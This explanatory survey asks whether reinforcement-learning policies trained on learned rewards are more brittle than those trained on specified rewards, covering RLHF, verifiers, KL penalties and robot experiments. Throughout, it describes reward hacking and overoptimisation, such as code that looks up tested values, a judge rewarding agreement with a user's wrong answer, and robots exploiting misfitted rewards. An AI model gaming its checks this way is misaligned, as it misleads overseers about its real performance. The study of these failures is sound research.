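# Are policies trained on learned rewards more brittle than policies trained on specified rewards?

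## What counts as a learned reward, a specified reward and a brittle policy?

In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, a program called the agent acts, receives a number called the reward, and adjusts its behaviour to get higher rewards later. Researchers have used this method to train programs that play video games, control robots and, in recent years, answer questions in ordinary language. The reward can come from a rule that people write, such as a game's scoring rule, or from a model that researchers fit to examples of human behaviour or judgement.

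Researchers disagree about which kind of reward is more robust. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026) describes the learned rewards behind chatbots as opaque and prone to break down under heavy optimisation. Casper, Davies and colleagues (2023), in *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, also list many flaws of learned rewards, but they hold that human feedback can make an agent less likely to exploit its reward than a hand-written proxy for the goal would. Testing either view requires defining the terms, because "learned" covers several methods and "brittle" covers several failures.

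### The reinforcement learning loop

Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, explains the reinforcement learning loop with a thermostat that has to keep a room at 70°F. The agent observes a state (the current temperature), picks an action (heater on or off), and receives a reward of 1 if the temperature is within two degrees of the target and 0 otherwise. The agent's rule for choosing actions is its policy. At first the policy is close to random and the temperature swings wildly. Over many rounds, the training algorithm makes rewarded actions more likely, and the policy may settle on something like "on below 70, off otherwise".

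Formally, the agent maximises the expected sum of its rewards over time. Later rewards usually count for less, because a discount factor γ between 0 and 1 multiplies each reward once for every step of delay. The total is then r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ and so on.

The loop is shorter for a language model because the state is a prompt, the action is the whole answer, and the answer receives a single reward. The model also starts with skills worth keeping, so developers often subtract from the reward a penalty that grows as the policy moves away from the starting model. They usually measure that distance with the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, which compares the probabilities that the two models assign to the same text. A coefficient β sets the weight of the penalty, and a larger β keeps the policy closer to the starting model.

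Nothing in this loop checks whether the reward matches what the designer wants. The true reward is the score that would match it. For the thermostat, this might be the comfort of the people in the room, which a temperature reading only approximates. Nobody knows the true reward exactly, except in experiments built to reveal it.

### Rewards learned from people

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) infers a reward from demonstrated behaviour, and ordinary reinforcement learning can then train an agent on that reward, as *Effective Reward Specification in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2024) explains. For example, a researcher might record an expert driver and search for a reward function under which the driver's choices are the best ones available. *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000), by Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell, posed the problem for optimal behaviour and derived three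 algorithms for it.

Many rewards can explain the same behaviour. A reward of zero everywhere explains any behaviour, because it makes every action equally good. *A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Arora and Doshi, 2018) counts accurate inference and generalisation among the field's central challenges. Researchers commonly add assumptions until the data single out one reward, according to *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022). But a wrong reward can still produce a good agent. The algorithm in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Abbeel and Ng, 2004) may never recover the expert's reward, yet it yields a policy that performs nearly as well as the expert, measured by that reward.

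Preference models learn from people's judgments instead of demonstrations, which helps because judging a task is often easier than doing it. In *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari* (Ibarz, Leike and colleagues, 2018), annotators compared pairs of clips of an agent playing a video game, each 25 agent steps long, or about 1.7 seconds. They could prefer one clip, call the two equal, or say that they couldn't be compared, in which case the researchers discarded the pair. A neural network then learned to assign a reward to each moment of play so that the preferred clips had higher total rewards.

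To turn scores into predicted choices, most preference models use the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical formula from 1952. If items A and B have scores r(A) and r(B), the probability that a person prefers A is

P(A preferred to B) = exp(r(A)) / (exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B)))

If A has a reward of 2 and B has a reward of 1, the model predicts that people will choose A 73% of the time, because exp(2) / (exp(2) + exp(1)) ≈ 7.39 / 10.11 ≈ 0.73. Rewards of 102 and 101 give the same prediction, because dividing the top and bottom of the fraction by exp(r(A)) shows that it depends only on the difference between the rewards. If the rewards are equal, the model predicts 50%, and if A's reward is 3 higher, it predicts 95%.

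Fitting the model means adjusting its scores to make the recorded choices as probable as possible. For each comparison, the training algorithm computes a loss, which is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the actual choice. In the worked case, the loss is 0.31 if the person chose A and 1.31 if the person chose B, so a less expected choice changes the scores more. Comparisons don't determine the reward's scale, and Ibarz and colleagues found that agents were very sensitive to it, so they rescaled the reward every 100,000 steps.

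Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) usually means training a policy against a preference model. Casper and colleagues divide it into collecting feedback, fitting the reward model, and optimising the policy. Lambert reports that InstructGPT, the OpenAI model whose training method ChatGPT followed, used 33,000 prompts to train the reward model and 31,000 for reinforcement learning. The steps can also repeat. In each cycle of the Atari work, the policy trained, the annotator compared clips of its latest behaviour, and the reward model trained on the new comparisons. The reward therefore kept changing while the policy learned from it.

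A trained judge is a model that grades answers for correctness or quality. An outcome reward model learns from answers labeled right or wrong and estimates the chance that a new answer is right. A process reward model grades each step of the reasoning. Developers can also give a general-purpose large language model (LLM) a question, two answers and written instructions for comparing them, and use its verdict as a training signal. This is called LLM-as-a-judge.

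### Rewards written as rules

A specified reward is one that a program computes using a rule people wrote, such as the familiar example of a game score, whether or not the rule captures the true reward. In CartPole, a standard task of balancing a pole on a cart, the agent gets a reward of 1 for every step on which the pole stays within 12 degrees of vertical and the cart stays on its track.

Rewards for robots require more design. A typical reward for a simulated walking robot adds forward speed and a bonus for staying upright, then subtracts a penalty for large motor forces. The designer chooses the weight of each term, and anything the designer leaves out of the formula, such as noise or joint wear, has no effect on the reward.

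For language models, the main use of specified rewards is reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), in which an automatic check scores each answer. Lambert gives the example of a prompt asking for the sum of the primes below 20. A short program extracts the final answer from the model's text and returns 1 if it is 77 and 0 otherwise. The steps leading to the answer do not affect the reward. If the prompt asks for a function that computes Fibonacci numbers, unit tests run the code on a few inputs and check, for instance, that the tenth number is 55. Some set-ups give partial credit for passing some of the tests. A function that merely looked up the tested values in a table would also pass, which is one way a specified reward can differ from the true reward.

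The verifier in RLVR is whatever checks the answers. A false positive occurs when it accepts a wrong answer, and a false negative when it rejects a right one. For example, a program that compares answers character by character can produce a false negative because it treats "0.5" and "1/2" as different.

### Between the two families

Verifiers can be language models as well as code. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of verifier errors, lists programs that match strings or run tests alongside language models that compare an answer with a reference. When a language model does the comparison, the reward has a written part, the reference answer, and a learned part, the model that judges whether two expressions are equivalent.

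Rubrics mix the two further. A rubric is a list of written criteria for one prompt, and a language model marks each criterion as met or not. *RubricArmor* (2026) defines the reward as the fraction of criteria the answer meets, so an answer that meets seven of ten earns 0.7. In one of Lambert's examples, the prompt asks for five obscure artefacts for a museum exhibit. The rubric requires exactly five distinct artefacts, which a program could nearly count, and a sense of intrigue, which an ordinary program could not detect. People or models write the criteria, but a trained model applies them, so the reward depends heavily on that model's quality, as *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) points out. A rubric reward can therefore fail because the rubric omits something important or because the model marks a criterion wrongly, and a better model fixes only the marking.

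Learned rewards can also be based partly on rules. In Constitutional AI, a method from Anthropic, a language model chooses between two answers according to a written principle, and a preference model then learns from those choices. In *Reasoning over mathematical objects*, Aggarwal, Ghazvininejad and colleagues (2026) train a language model on verifiable rewards until it judges well, then use its judgements to train a second model. In most of their Atari runs, Ibarz and colleagues had a program, rather than a person, choose between clips according to the game score, so the learned reward imitated a specified one.

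"Learned" and "specified" are the ends of a range. For a reward between them, it matters which part is a model fitted to data, because that part may give arbitrary values on inputs unlike its training data.

### Four senses of "brittle"

In reward hacking, a policy learns during training to raise the training reward through behaviour that does not serve the true reward. Suppose the thermostat's sensor hangs directly above the heater. A policy that fires the heater in short bursts keeps the sensor at 70 degrees and collects full reward while the far side of the room stays cold. Overoptimisation is the corresponding pattern over time. The true reward rises with the training reward for a while, peaks, and then stalls or falls while the training reward keeps rising. Lambert distinguishes this from overfitting, where a model does well on examples it has seen and badly on new ones. An overoptimised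 policy can keep earning high training reward on new examples, but the training reward is no longer a good measure of the true reward.

A reward may also work for one agent and fail for the next. For example, a learned reward for the thermostat might be fitted while training an agent that never lets the room get above 80 degrees. The reward model then has no data about a room at 95 degrees, so its score there could be anything. This does no harm until someone freezes the reward and trains a new agent on it from scratch. If the new agent's early, random behaviour takes the room to 95 degrees and the score there happens to be high, the agent learns to keep it there. The original agent's success was evidence about the reward only at the temperatures that agent visited.

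The finished policy can also break when conditions change, even if its reward was perfect. A thermostat trained with a light electric heater may learn to heat until the room reaches 70 degrees. The same policy overshoots every time with heavy radiators that stay hot for an hour after shutting off. The difference between training conditions and later ones is called distribution shift.

Finally, an adversary can defeat the finished policy. For example, someone who holds an ice pack against the sensor can make the policy overheat the room. Because an adversary searches for the most damaging input, a policy may cope with nearly everything that happens by accident and still fail under attack. For chatbots, the typical attack is a jailbreak, a prompt that gets the model to drop its restrictions, and Casper and colleagues note that RLHF has not made models robust to jailbreaks. That alone does not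 show that learned rewards are at fault, because testing whether the preference model contributed would require a comparison with a similar model trained on a different kind of reward.

The same caution applies to distribution shift, because a policy trained on a correct reward can still fail in a new room or under attack. Reward hacking and failed retraining, by contrast, point to an error in the reward.

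### What a fair comparison needs

The cleanest experiment trains two policies on the same task, with the same starting point, algorithm and training budget, and changes only the reward. It then scores both policies by the true reward.

The conditions are easy to break without noticing. Developers who use RLHF usually keep the KL penalty, but according to Lambert, many developers of reasoning models have dropped it for RLVR. Comparing an RLHF chatbot with one of those reasoning models would measure the effect of the penalty as well as the reward. The budget matters because overoptimisation sets in late, so stopping training early can make a poor reward look safe. For language models, the number of training steps may not be the right measure, since two runs of equal length can end at very different distances from the starting model.

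Each policy tends to score well on the reward that trained it, so scoring requires an independent measure. When the true reward is unavailable, researchers use an oracle reward, a more trusted score kept out of training. Gupta and Joshi recommend reporting an oracle reward alongside the training reward. An oracle can also be wrong, particularly if it is a model with the same weaknesses as the reward it is meant to check.

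The comparison also depends on which specified reward the other policy trains on. If it is the true reward, the experiment measures how much is lost by having to learn a reward, and the other policy has the advantage of training on the score later used to evaluate it. If it is an imperfect hand-written rule, the experiment tests whether learning a reward works better than writing one, and the policy trained on the learned reward could do better. Much of the disagreement between researchers seems to come from this difference. Casper and colleagues have hand-written proxies in mind when they credit human feedback with reducing reward hacking. Lambert, writing about mathematics and code, says most set-ups do without a learned reward because models there are robust to overoptimisation. Checking the final answer to a sum comes very close to measuring the true reward, which may not be the case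 for a formula for graceful walking.

Experiments that meet all these conditions are rare because people use learned rewards mostly where no good rule exists. *RubricHub* (2026) observes that RLVR needs tasks with a clear ground truth. Nobody has a program that scores condolence letters, for example, so nobody can train a policy on a specified reward for that task and compare it with one trained on a preference model. Nor can anyone measure precisely how far the preference model's errors have moved its policy away from writing good letters.

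Researchers usually get around this by picking a task that has a rule and hiding the rule from the agent. Ibarz and colleagues chose Atari games partly because the game score provides a true reward to grade against. They also used the score to generate the preference labels, which let them run many simulations. But labels computed from the score contain no errors from fatigue or misunderstanding, so these results are better evidence about learning from comparisons than about learning from people. For language models, Aggarwal and colleagues tested a conventional reward model, a rule-based verifier and their own trained judge on the same mathematics and physics problems.

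Released language models are of little help in comparing the two kinds of reward, because developers tend to combine them. The last stage of training for DeepSeek-R1, an open reasoning model from 2025, used verifiable rewards for reasoning problems and preference models for general requests. If that model is brittle on some task, we can't tell from its training history which reward caused it.

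## Why might errors in a learned reward make a policy fail?

A learned reward can agree closely with the true reward on its training data and still produce a bad policy. Fitting the reward minimises the average error over the data, so a mistake about a rare behaviour has little effect on the average. Optimising a policy then searches for the behaviour with the highest learned reward, which may be a rare one whose reward is mistakenly high. Fluri, Lang and colleagues call this an error-regret mismatch in *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions* (2025), where regret is the true reward that a policy loses compared with the best possible policy.

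Suppose an agent can behave in three ways:

| Behaviour | Share of the data | True reward | Learned reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60% | 1 | 1 |
| B | 39.9% | 0 | 0 |
| C | 0.1% | −10 | 2 |

The learned reward is correct for A and B but off by 12 for C. Since C makes up a thousandth of the data, the mean absolute error is only 0.012. The reward also looks good as a preference model, because it correctly ranks 99.6% of pairs of different behaviours drawn from the data. But a policy that maximises it chooses C every time and gets a true reward of −10, while the behaviour in the data averages 0.59. Checking more data may not reveal the problem, because a random sample of 1,000 behaviours has a 37% chance of containing no C.

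### How small does the error have to be?

Fluri and colleagues study when the data rule out this kind of failure. They measure the learned reward's average error as a fraction of the range of true rewards, and they scale regret from 0 for the best policy to 1 for the worst. For an allowed error ε and an allowed regret L, they call a data distribution safe if every policy that is optimal for a learned reward with an average error of at most ε has regret below L.

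Their first theorem is positive. If the data give some probability to every action in every state, then for any L above 0 there is an ε small enough to make the data safe. As the average error shrinks towards zero, the learned reward has to approach the true reward everywhere, including on C, and eventually the two rewards favour the same policies. Lukas Fluri's summary of the paper gives a value of ε that is small enough:

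ε < (1 − γ)/√2 × (range of J / range of R) × (smallest probability in the data) × L

Here R is the true reward for a single action, J is a policy's expected total reward, and γ is the discount factor. For an agent that repeatedly chooses between A, B and C, the terms before the smallest probability equal 1/√2, and the smallest probability is 0.001. Even with L = 1, which rules out only the worst possible policy, ε must be below about 0.0007. True rewards span 11 points, so the mean absolute error must be below 0.0078.

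C overtakes A once C's learned reward passes 1. This takes an error of 11 on C, which makes up a thousandth of the data, so the average error is 0.011. If C were one behaviour in a million, an average error of 0.000011 would be enough. A language model can write so many different answers that the rarest have probabilities close to zero, so the average error needed to rule this out is too small to achieve.

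The negative results start with a fixed bound ε on the learned reward's average error. Suppose a bad policy keeps to behaviours that together make up less than ε of the data. Then some learned reward has an average error within ε and makes that policy optimal. This reward gives the rare behaviours a very high score and matches the true reward everywhere else. If there are at least 1/ε bad policies that share no behaviours, no data distribution is safe, because they can't each make up more than ε of the data. If ε is 1%, a hundred such policies are enough. Fluri's example is a chatbot that can give the same harmful answer in many styles, such as with a cat emoji in place of every space. Training data will almost certainly miss some of these styles.

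These worst-case results prove that a bad reward model with a low average error exists, so a low average error doesn't guarantee a good policy. They don't establish how likely training is to produce such a model, or how often policies fail in practice. Fluri points out that deep learning often does better than the worst case.

### How much does a KL penalty help?

A KL penalty discourages the policy from making rare behaviour common. If the data serve as the reference, the best policy under the penalty gives each behaviour a probability proportional to

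share of the data × exp(learned reward / β)

where β is the weight of the penalty. *GARDO* (2025), a paper on image generators, uses this formula to derive the ratio between the probabilities of any two outputs. For C and A, the ratio is (0.001/0.6) × exp((2 − 1)/β). The first factor is C's handicap for being rare, which stays at 1/600. The second is its advantage from the mistaken score, and it grows from 2.7 at β = 1 to about 22,000 at β = 0.1.

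| Policy | Probability of A | Probability of C | Expected learned reward | Expected true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference (the data) | 60% | 0.1% | 0.60 | 0.59 |
| β = 1 | 80.1% | 0.4% | 0.81 | 0.76 |
| β = 0.6 | 88.2% | 0.8% | 0.90 | 0.80 |
| β = 0.2 | 79.9% | 19.8% | 1.19 | −1.18 |
| β = 0.1 | 2.7% | 97.3% | 1.97 | −9.71 |

At first, weakening the penalty improves the policy, mostly by replacing B with A. C becomes several times more common but remains rare. Below about β = 0.16, C is more likely than A. As β falls, the true reward peaks near β = 0.6 and then collapses, while the learned reward keeps rising. Researchers have also measured this effect, called overoptimisation, in language models. A developer who saw only the learned reward would have no reason to stop at 0.6.

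Fluri and colleagues prove similar results for training with a penalty. If the data cover everything and the error is low enough, the penalised policy has less regret than the reference policy, provided the reference wasn't already the best choice under the penalised true reward. But for any fixed error and penalty weight, the data are unsafe if a worst-possible policy relies on behaviour that is rare enough in the data. They also prove that in RLHF, with comparisons sampled from the reference model and a KL penalty, the guarantee fails if every prompt has at least one bad answer that the reference model is sufficiently unlikely to give. They expect real language models to meet this condition, because these models assign tiny probabilities to most possible answers.

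The penalty's effect also depends on how it measures distance. KL divergence grows only with the logarithm of rarity, so it is 6.9 for a policy that always chooses C. Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, propose the chi-squared divergence, which grows in proportion to rarity and is 999 for the same policy. They prove that a penalty based on it gives a lower bound on the improvement in true reward. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) gives the required weight as the learned reward's standard deviation times √(1 − r²), where r is its correlation with the true reward in the reference data. In the example, r is 0.77 and the weight is 0.31. With a penalty of 0.31 times the square root of the chi-squared divergence, the policy chooses C 0.4% of the time and the expected true reward rises to about 0.95, higher than with any KL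 penalty in this example. However, the weight depends on r, and estimating r requires true rewards for behaviours as rare as C.

### Does training actually find the rare mistakes?

The table shows the best policy for each β, but training may stop long before reaching it. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (Shang, Strauss and colleagues, 2026) studies policy gradient methods, the usual way to train language models with reinforcement learning. In the simplest version of its model, the push towards an output equals the output's current probability times its reward minus the policy's average reward. At the start of training in our example, the push towards A is 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24 and the push towards C is 0.001 × 1.4 = 0.0014. The push towards A is about 170 times as strong, even though C has the higher score.

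Shang and colleagues prove that if two rewards differ only on outputs that are improbable enough at the start, training on either one for a fixed time gives nearly the same policy. They also find that some errors help. A common but mediocre output can hold up training for a long time, and scoring it too low lets the policy move on to a better one. But the longer the training, the rarer the misscored outputs must be at the start for the theorem to apply, and the limit on their initial probability shrinks exponentially with training time. The proofs also assume a simplified policy, a single prompt and exact gradients.

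*How to post-train on a surrogate* (Dandapanthula, Sadhuka and colleagues, 2026) provides evidence that real training can find uncommon mistakes in a reward. The researchers had a 4-billion-parameter language model write clinical notes from conversations between doctors and patients, and a second language model scored the notes for completeness. The second model overrated notes with invented vital signs. At the start, 1.6% of notes contained three or more invented signs. When the researchers revised the scoring instructions using eight typical notes and then trained the writer for 128 updates, the share rose to 19.8%. When they instead chose the eight notes by a method that favours outputs that training might make common, the share fell to 1.0%. Another language model, not a physician, identified the invented signs. An error on 1.6% of outputs is also much easier to find than one on 0.1%,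 so the experiment doesn't show what happens with very rare mistakes.

In a second experiment they calculated the optimal policy directly, as in the table above. A language model answered trivia questions after a user had suggested a wrong answer, and a judge rewarded agreement with the user. The model's error rate was 3.1% before optimisation and 37.7% after it, at a penalty weight equivalent to β = 0.25. Correcting the judge with 256 labels on the model's ordinary answers left the error rate above 33%, because 97% of those labels were for correct answers. With 256 labels from their own sampling method, half of which were for wrong answers, the error rate was 2.1%, so the number of labels mattered less than whether they covered the overrated answers.

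### When errors have heavy tails

A strong KL penalty prevents the failure in the three-behaviour example. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) describes errors for which even a very small KL divergence does not prevent failure. These errors have heavy-tailed distributions, in which the probability of extreme values shrinks more slowly than any exponential.

For example, suppose the chance that the reference model's output scores above t is 1/t², so one output in a million scores above 1,000. A policy that produces such outputs 1% of the time, and otherwise copies the reference model, raises the average learned reward by about 20 at a KL divergence of only 0.08. If the policy instead produces outputs that score above a million, but only 0.001% of the time, the gain is still about 20 and the divergence drops to 0.00015. Kwa and colleagues prove that with a heavy-tailed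 reward, policies can achieve arbitrarily high average reward at arbitrarily small divergence. If the high scores are errors, the true reward may not improve at all, because the policy behaves like the reference model almost all the time.

If the errors have light tails, a limit on the divergence does limit the gain in learned reward. If the errors are also independent of the true reward, and the true reward has no upper limit, weakening the penalty raises the true reward without bound. Independence is a strong assumption, though. Kwa and colleagues give a counterexample in which the errors have light tails and average zero at every level of true reward, but only middling answers have any error. The very highest scores go to middling answers with large positive errors, so selecting for them brings the true reward back to the average.

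Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, drop the assumption that the error is independent of the goal. When both are normally distributed and the goal varies more than the error, selecting for high scores still improves the goal. They also construct a heavy-tailed case in which the same selection drives the goal to its minimum. The goal falls faster there when the tail is lighter, so the damage doesn't depend only on how heavy the tail is.

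Kwa and colleagues examined two open reward models and found mostly light tails. One of them, Starling 7B-alpha, gave roughly normally distributed scores to 16,000 texts from a chatbot. They also searched for token sequences with unusually high scores. Using the best one 1% of the time would have produced a divergence of 13.35 and raised the average reward by less than 0.03. The search covered a tiny part of the possible texts, so extreme scores may exist elsewhere, but heavy tails are probably not the main reason for overoptimisation in models like these. Kwa and colleagues instead suspect a dependence between error and quality, as in their counterexample.

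### Large errors that do no harm

A reward can be far from the true reward and still have the same best policy. If a learned reward adds 100 to every true reward in the example, A, B and C score 101, 100 and 90. The mean absolute error is 100, more than 8,000 times the earlier 0.012, but the optimiser correctly chooses A. Adding a constant also leaves the best policy unchanged under a KL penalty, because the constant cancels when the probabilities are scaled to add up to one. Multiplying all rewards by 10 also preserves their order, but under a KL penalty it has the same effect as dividing β by 10.

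Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, identified a much larger family of harmless changes, known as potential shaping. Choose any function Φ that assigns a number, called a potential, to each state. When the agent moves from state s to state s′, the new reward is

R′ = R + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Suppose a robot should reach a door, γ is 0.9, and Φ is 10 near the door and 0 far from it. Moving closer adds a bonus of 0.9 × 10 − 0 = 9. Moving back subtracts 10, which discounting reduces to 9 because it happens one step later, so the round trip adds nothing. If the designer had given a bonus of 9 for each approach and forgotten the penalty for moving away, the robot could accumulate reward forever by moving back and forth. Ng and colleagues traced some well-known bugs in hand-designed rewards to bonuses that lack this form.

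The same cancellation works over any sequence of states because each potential is added on arrival and subtracted on departure, as the proof in *Calculus on MDPs* (2022) shows. When the agent continues indefinitely and the potentials are bounded, only −Φ(starting state) remains. No policy can change the starting state, so the ranking of policies stays the same. Ng and colleagues also proved that any other change to the reward, apart from positive rescaling, can make a worse policy optimal in some environment.

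Average error is therefore a poor measure, since an average error of 0.012 can be disastrous and one of 100 can be harmless. In *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions*, Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2020) designed a distance between rewards that ignores shaping and scale. They proved that a small distance limits regret, but the limit is looser when the optimal policies visit situations that are rare in the data used for the comparison. A better measure of error avoids counting harmless shaping as error, but it can't make up for missing data about C.

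### Is any of this specific to learned rewards?

The example applies whether the reward is learned or specified. A could be a correct program, B a program that fails its tests, and C a program that deletes the user's files but runs fast enough to earn a speed bonus. If a hand-written formula gave C a score of 2, the policy would fail in the same way.

The general theorems also apply to both learned and specified rewards. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, call a reward unhackable if raising it can never lower the true reward. When the agent can use any policy, including ones that choose actions at random, a reward is unhackable only if it is constant or ranks policies exactly as the true reward does. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) restates this result and a more hopeful one, that imperfect but unhackable rewards usually exist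 for a finite set of policies.

*Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Bai and colleagues, 2023) tested how often optimising an imperfect reward eventually lowers the true reward in small simulated environments. The imperfect rewards were blends of the true reward and a random one, so they were neither learned nor designed. In 19.3% of the experiments, the true reward rose and then fell as optimisation increased. Imperfection alone can therefore cause overoptimisation, though it usually didn't in these environments.

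Any gap between learned and specified rewards must therefore come from the errors each kind tends to make. One difference is how high a mistaken score can be. A verifier that returns only 0 or 1 can accept C by mistake, but it can't score C above A. If both score 1 in the example, weakening the KL penalty removes B and leaves A and C in their original ratio of 600 to 1. The expected true reward then approaches 0.98 instead of falling towards −10. A 0-or-1 reward also can't have heavy tails. But these advantages come from the limited scale, and a developer could also convert a learned judge's scores to 0 and 1. Some specified rewards have no such limit. Kwa and colleagues mention trading profits, which are heavy-tailed, and warn that capping them would teach an agent to ignore huge losses.

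Even a verifier that gives a reward of only 0 or 1 can make training reduce accuracy. Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, analyse a verifier that accepts every right answer and some wrong ones. Suppose that at first 45% of the policy's answers are right and another 5% are wrong but accepted. If those shares later become 42% and 18%, the average reward rises from 0.5 to 0.6 while accuracy falls. This can happen because a language model uses the same parameters for all its answers, so an update that favours right answers over rejected ones may favour accepted wrong answers even more. Moya and colleagues prove that no one can detect the problem from the training record alone, and that regularisation can't guarantee a fix without extra information about which answers are correct. On a hard problem where the policy never finds the right answer, accepted wrong answers are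 the only source of reward.

Learned and specified rewards also differ in how they score unfamiliar inputs. A program that checks whether the final answer is 77 returns 0 for nearly every strange text, because it rejects by default. A neural network has no such default, and sometimes gives strange inputs spuriously high scores. Laidlaw and colleagues note that learned rewards often fail to generalise beyond the behaviour they were trained on, and optimisation tends to push a policy beyond that behaviour. But a formula that rewards a simulated robot for forward speed has no safe default either, since it rewards any strange movement that is fast enough. On this reasoning, the disadvantage of learned rewards should be largest relative to strict answer checkers and much smaller relative to hand-designed formulas.

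## How do agents trained on learned and true rewards compare in games and robot simulations?

In video games and robot simulators, researchers can use the built-in score as the true reward and compare agents trained on it with agents trained on a learned reward. The learned reward worked as well as the true one or better in some of these experiments, but in others it produced a policy that almost never completed its task.

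### Learned rewards that kept up

*Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) compared learned and true rewards on eight simulated robot tasks and seven Atari games. The learned reward came from comparisons of short clips. Either a person or a program made these comparisons during training, and the program always picked the clip with the higher true reward. Ibarz and colleagues also learned rewards this way in their later Atari work.

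On the robot tasks, agents trained on a reward learned from 700 comparisons did nearly as well as agents trained on the true reward, although their training was less stable. With 1,400 comparisons from the program, they did slightly better. Christiano and colleagues suggest that the learned reward was better shaped because it rewarded any behaviour that usually comes before high reward, which lets a policy improve before it first succeeds. The advantage might disappear if the agent trained on the true reward had more training, since some kinds of shaping, such as potential shaping, leave the best policy unchanged.

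Human judges sometimes added useful guidance of their own. In Enduro, a racing game, an agent acting at random rarely overtakes another car, so it learns little from the game score at first. The judges tended to reward any progress towards overtaking, and the policy trained on their comparisons beat the one trained on the score. For Ant, a walking robot, the judges had instructions to prefer clips in which the robot stood upright. Their comparisons worked significantly better than the program's, even though the true reward also included a bonus for staying upright.

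The learned reward worked less well in most of the Atari games. On BeamRider and Pong, agents trained on 3,300 comparisons from the program matched or nearly matched those trained on the true reward, but on Breakout and Space Invaders, agents trained on the learned reward never caught up. On Qbert, the agent trained on 5,500 human comparisons failed to beat the first level, perhaps because short clips of that game are confusing. Each result with human judges comes from a single run, so small differences mean little.

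Later work also suggests that the method of fitting the reward matters. *ResponseRank* (2025) describes reward models that had nearly the same accuracy as standard Bradley-Terry models but trained better control policies, and again suggests better shaping as the reason. In *Learning Acrobatic Flight from Preferences* (2025), policies trained with a standard preference method reached 55.2% of the performance of policies trained on a hand-shaped reward in drone acrobatics. Policies trained with a group of reward models that estimated their own uncertainty reached 88.4%.

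### Accurate rewards that produced failing policies

*Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning* (Tien, He and colleagues, 2022) found much larger gaps. Its main experiment used three simulated tasks. In Reacher, a two-jointed arm must touch a target. In Feeding, a robot brings a spoonful of food to a person's mouth, and in Itch Scratching, it scratches a spot on a person's arm.

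For each task, the researchers trained an expert policy on the true reward and recorded 324 attempts, replacing between 0% and 100% of the expert's actions with random ones. They compared every pair of attempts, using the true reward to label the 52,326 preferences without error. They fitted a reward model to these preferences and trained a policy on it for a million steps. They trained a second policy the same way on the true reward. They averaged the results over three runs.

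| Task | Reward model's accuracy on new pairs | Success with learned reward | Success with true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reacher | 96.6% | 10.0% | 82.7% |
| Feeding | 97.6% | 60.3% | 99.0% |
| Itch Scratching | 92.8% | 1.3% | 97.0% |

A policy can fail because its reward is wrong, or because the reinforcement learning algorithm didn't find behaviour that earns a high reward. To tell these apart, Tien and colleagues scored the failing and successful policies with the learned reward. In Reacher, the failing policy scored 45.0 and the successful one 3.4, so the algorithm had found behaviour with a high learned reward, and the reward was wrong. The same was true in the other two tasks. The faulty reward also distinguishes these failures from goal misgeneralisation, in which a policy learns the wrong goal from a correct reward.

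The check sometimes shows that the problem lies in the algorithm rather than the reward. In HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot, the policy trained on the true reward scored 816 under the learned reward, while the policy trained on the learned reward scored only 191, so the algorithm had failed to optimize the reward it was given.

In Feeding, the reward model wrongly rewarded moving the spoon past the mouth. Let d be the spoon's position relative to the mouth in centimetres, negative in front of the mouth and positive behind it. One part of the true reward penalises distance from the mouth, so it is proportional to −|d|. Nearly all the recorded attempts approached from the front, where −|d| equals d, and the reward model learned to reward d. Ten centimetres behind the mouth, however, −|d| is −10 and d is +10. The policy therefore moved the spoon towards the back of the person's head.

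In the Reacher data, high joint speeds were very weakly correlated with high reward, so the reward model gave speed a small positive weight. This hardly mattered at ordinary speeds, but the policy learned to fold the arm and spin it much faster than in any recorded attempt, which received a higher learned reward than touching the target. In this kind of error, called causal confusion, the model relies on something that accompanies good behaviour in the data but doesn't make it good.

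More data raised the success rate in Feeding from 5.7% with 780 preferences to 43.7% with 7,140 and 60.3% with the full set, but in Itch Scratching it raised the rate only from zero to 1.3%. Tien and colleagues also tried penalising behaviour that differed from the recorded attempts, using another neural network to estimate the KL divergence. Performance got worse, apparently because the policy exploited that network's errors too.

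### What makes causal confusion worse

Irrelevant inputs can mislead a reward model. The true reward in Reacher depends only on the distance to the target and the force applied at the joints, but the reward model also received joint angles and speeds. When Tien and colleagues removed the irrelevant inputs, the policy improved greatly, and its performance fell almost linearly as they added them back. In Feeding, removing irrelevant inputs didn't help, because the misleading input was the spoon's position relative to the mouth, which the true reward also uses.

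Mislabelling a few pairs made policies far worse without lowering the reward model's accuracy on new pairs. The researchers simulated a judge who sometimes picks the worse of two similar attempts, which mislabelled fewer than 3% of pairs. In Feeding, they also measured how far the learned rewards were from the true reward, using Gleave and colleagues' distance, which ignores differences in shaping and scale. The reward fitted to noisy labels was closer to the true reward than the one fitted to perfect labels on the recorded attempts (0.136 against 0.165), but further away on the states that policies visited during reinforcement learning (0.164 against 0.130).

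Missing information caused the sharpest drop in success. With every relevant input, one version of the learned Feeding reward produced a policy that succeeded 97.3% of the time. Without information about the food, success fell to 4.0%, because the robot brought the spoon to the mouth but spilled the food on the way. A policy trained on the true reward succeeded 99.0% of the time without information about the food, but the simulator still counted the food when it computed that policy's reward. The comparison therefore shows that a reward model needs more information than a policy does, not that preferences are a poor source of rewards.

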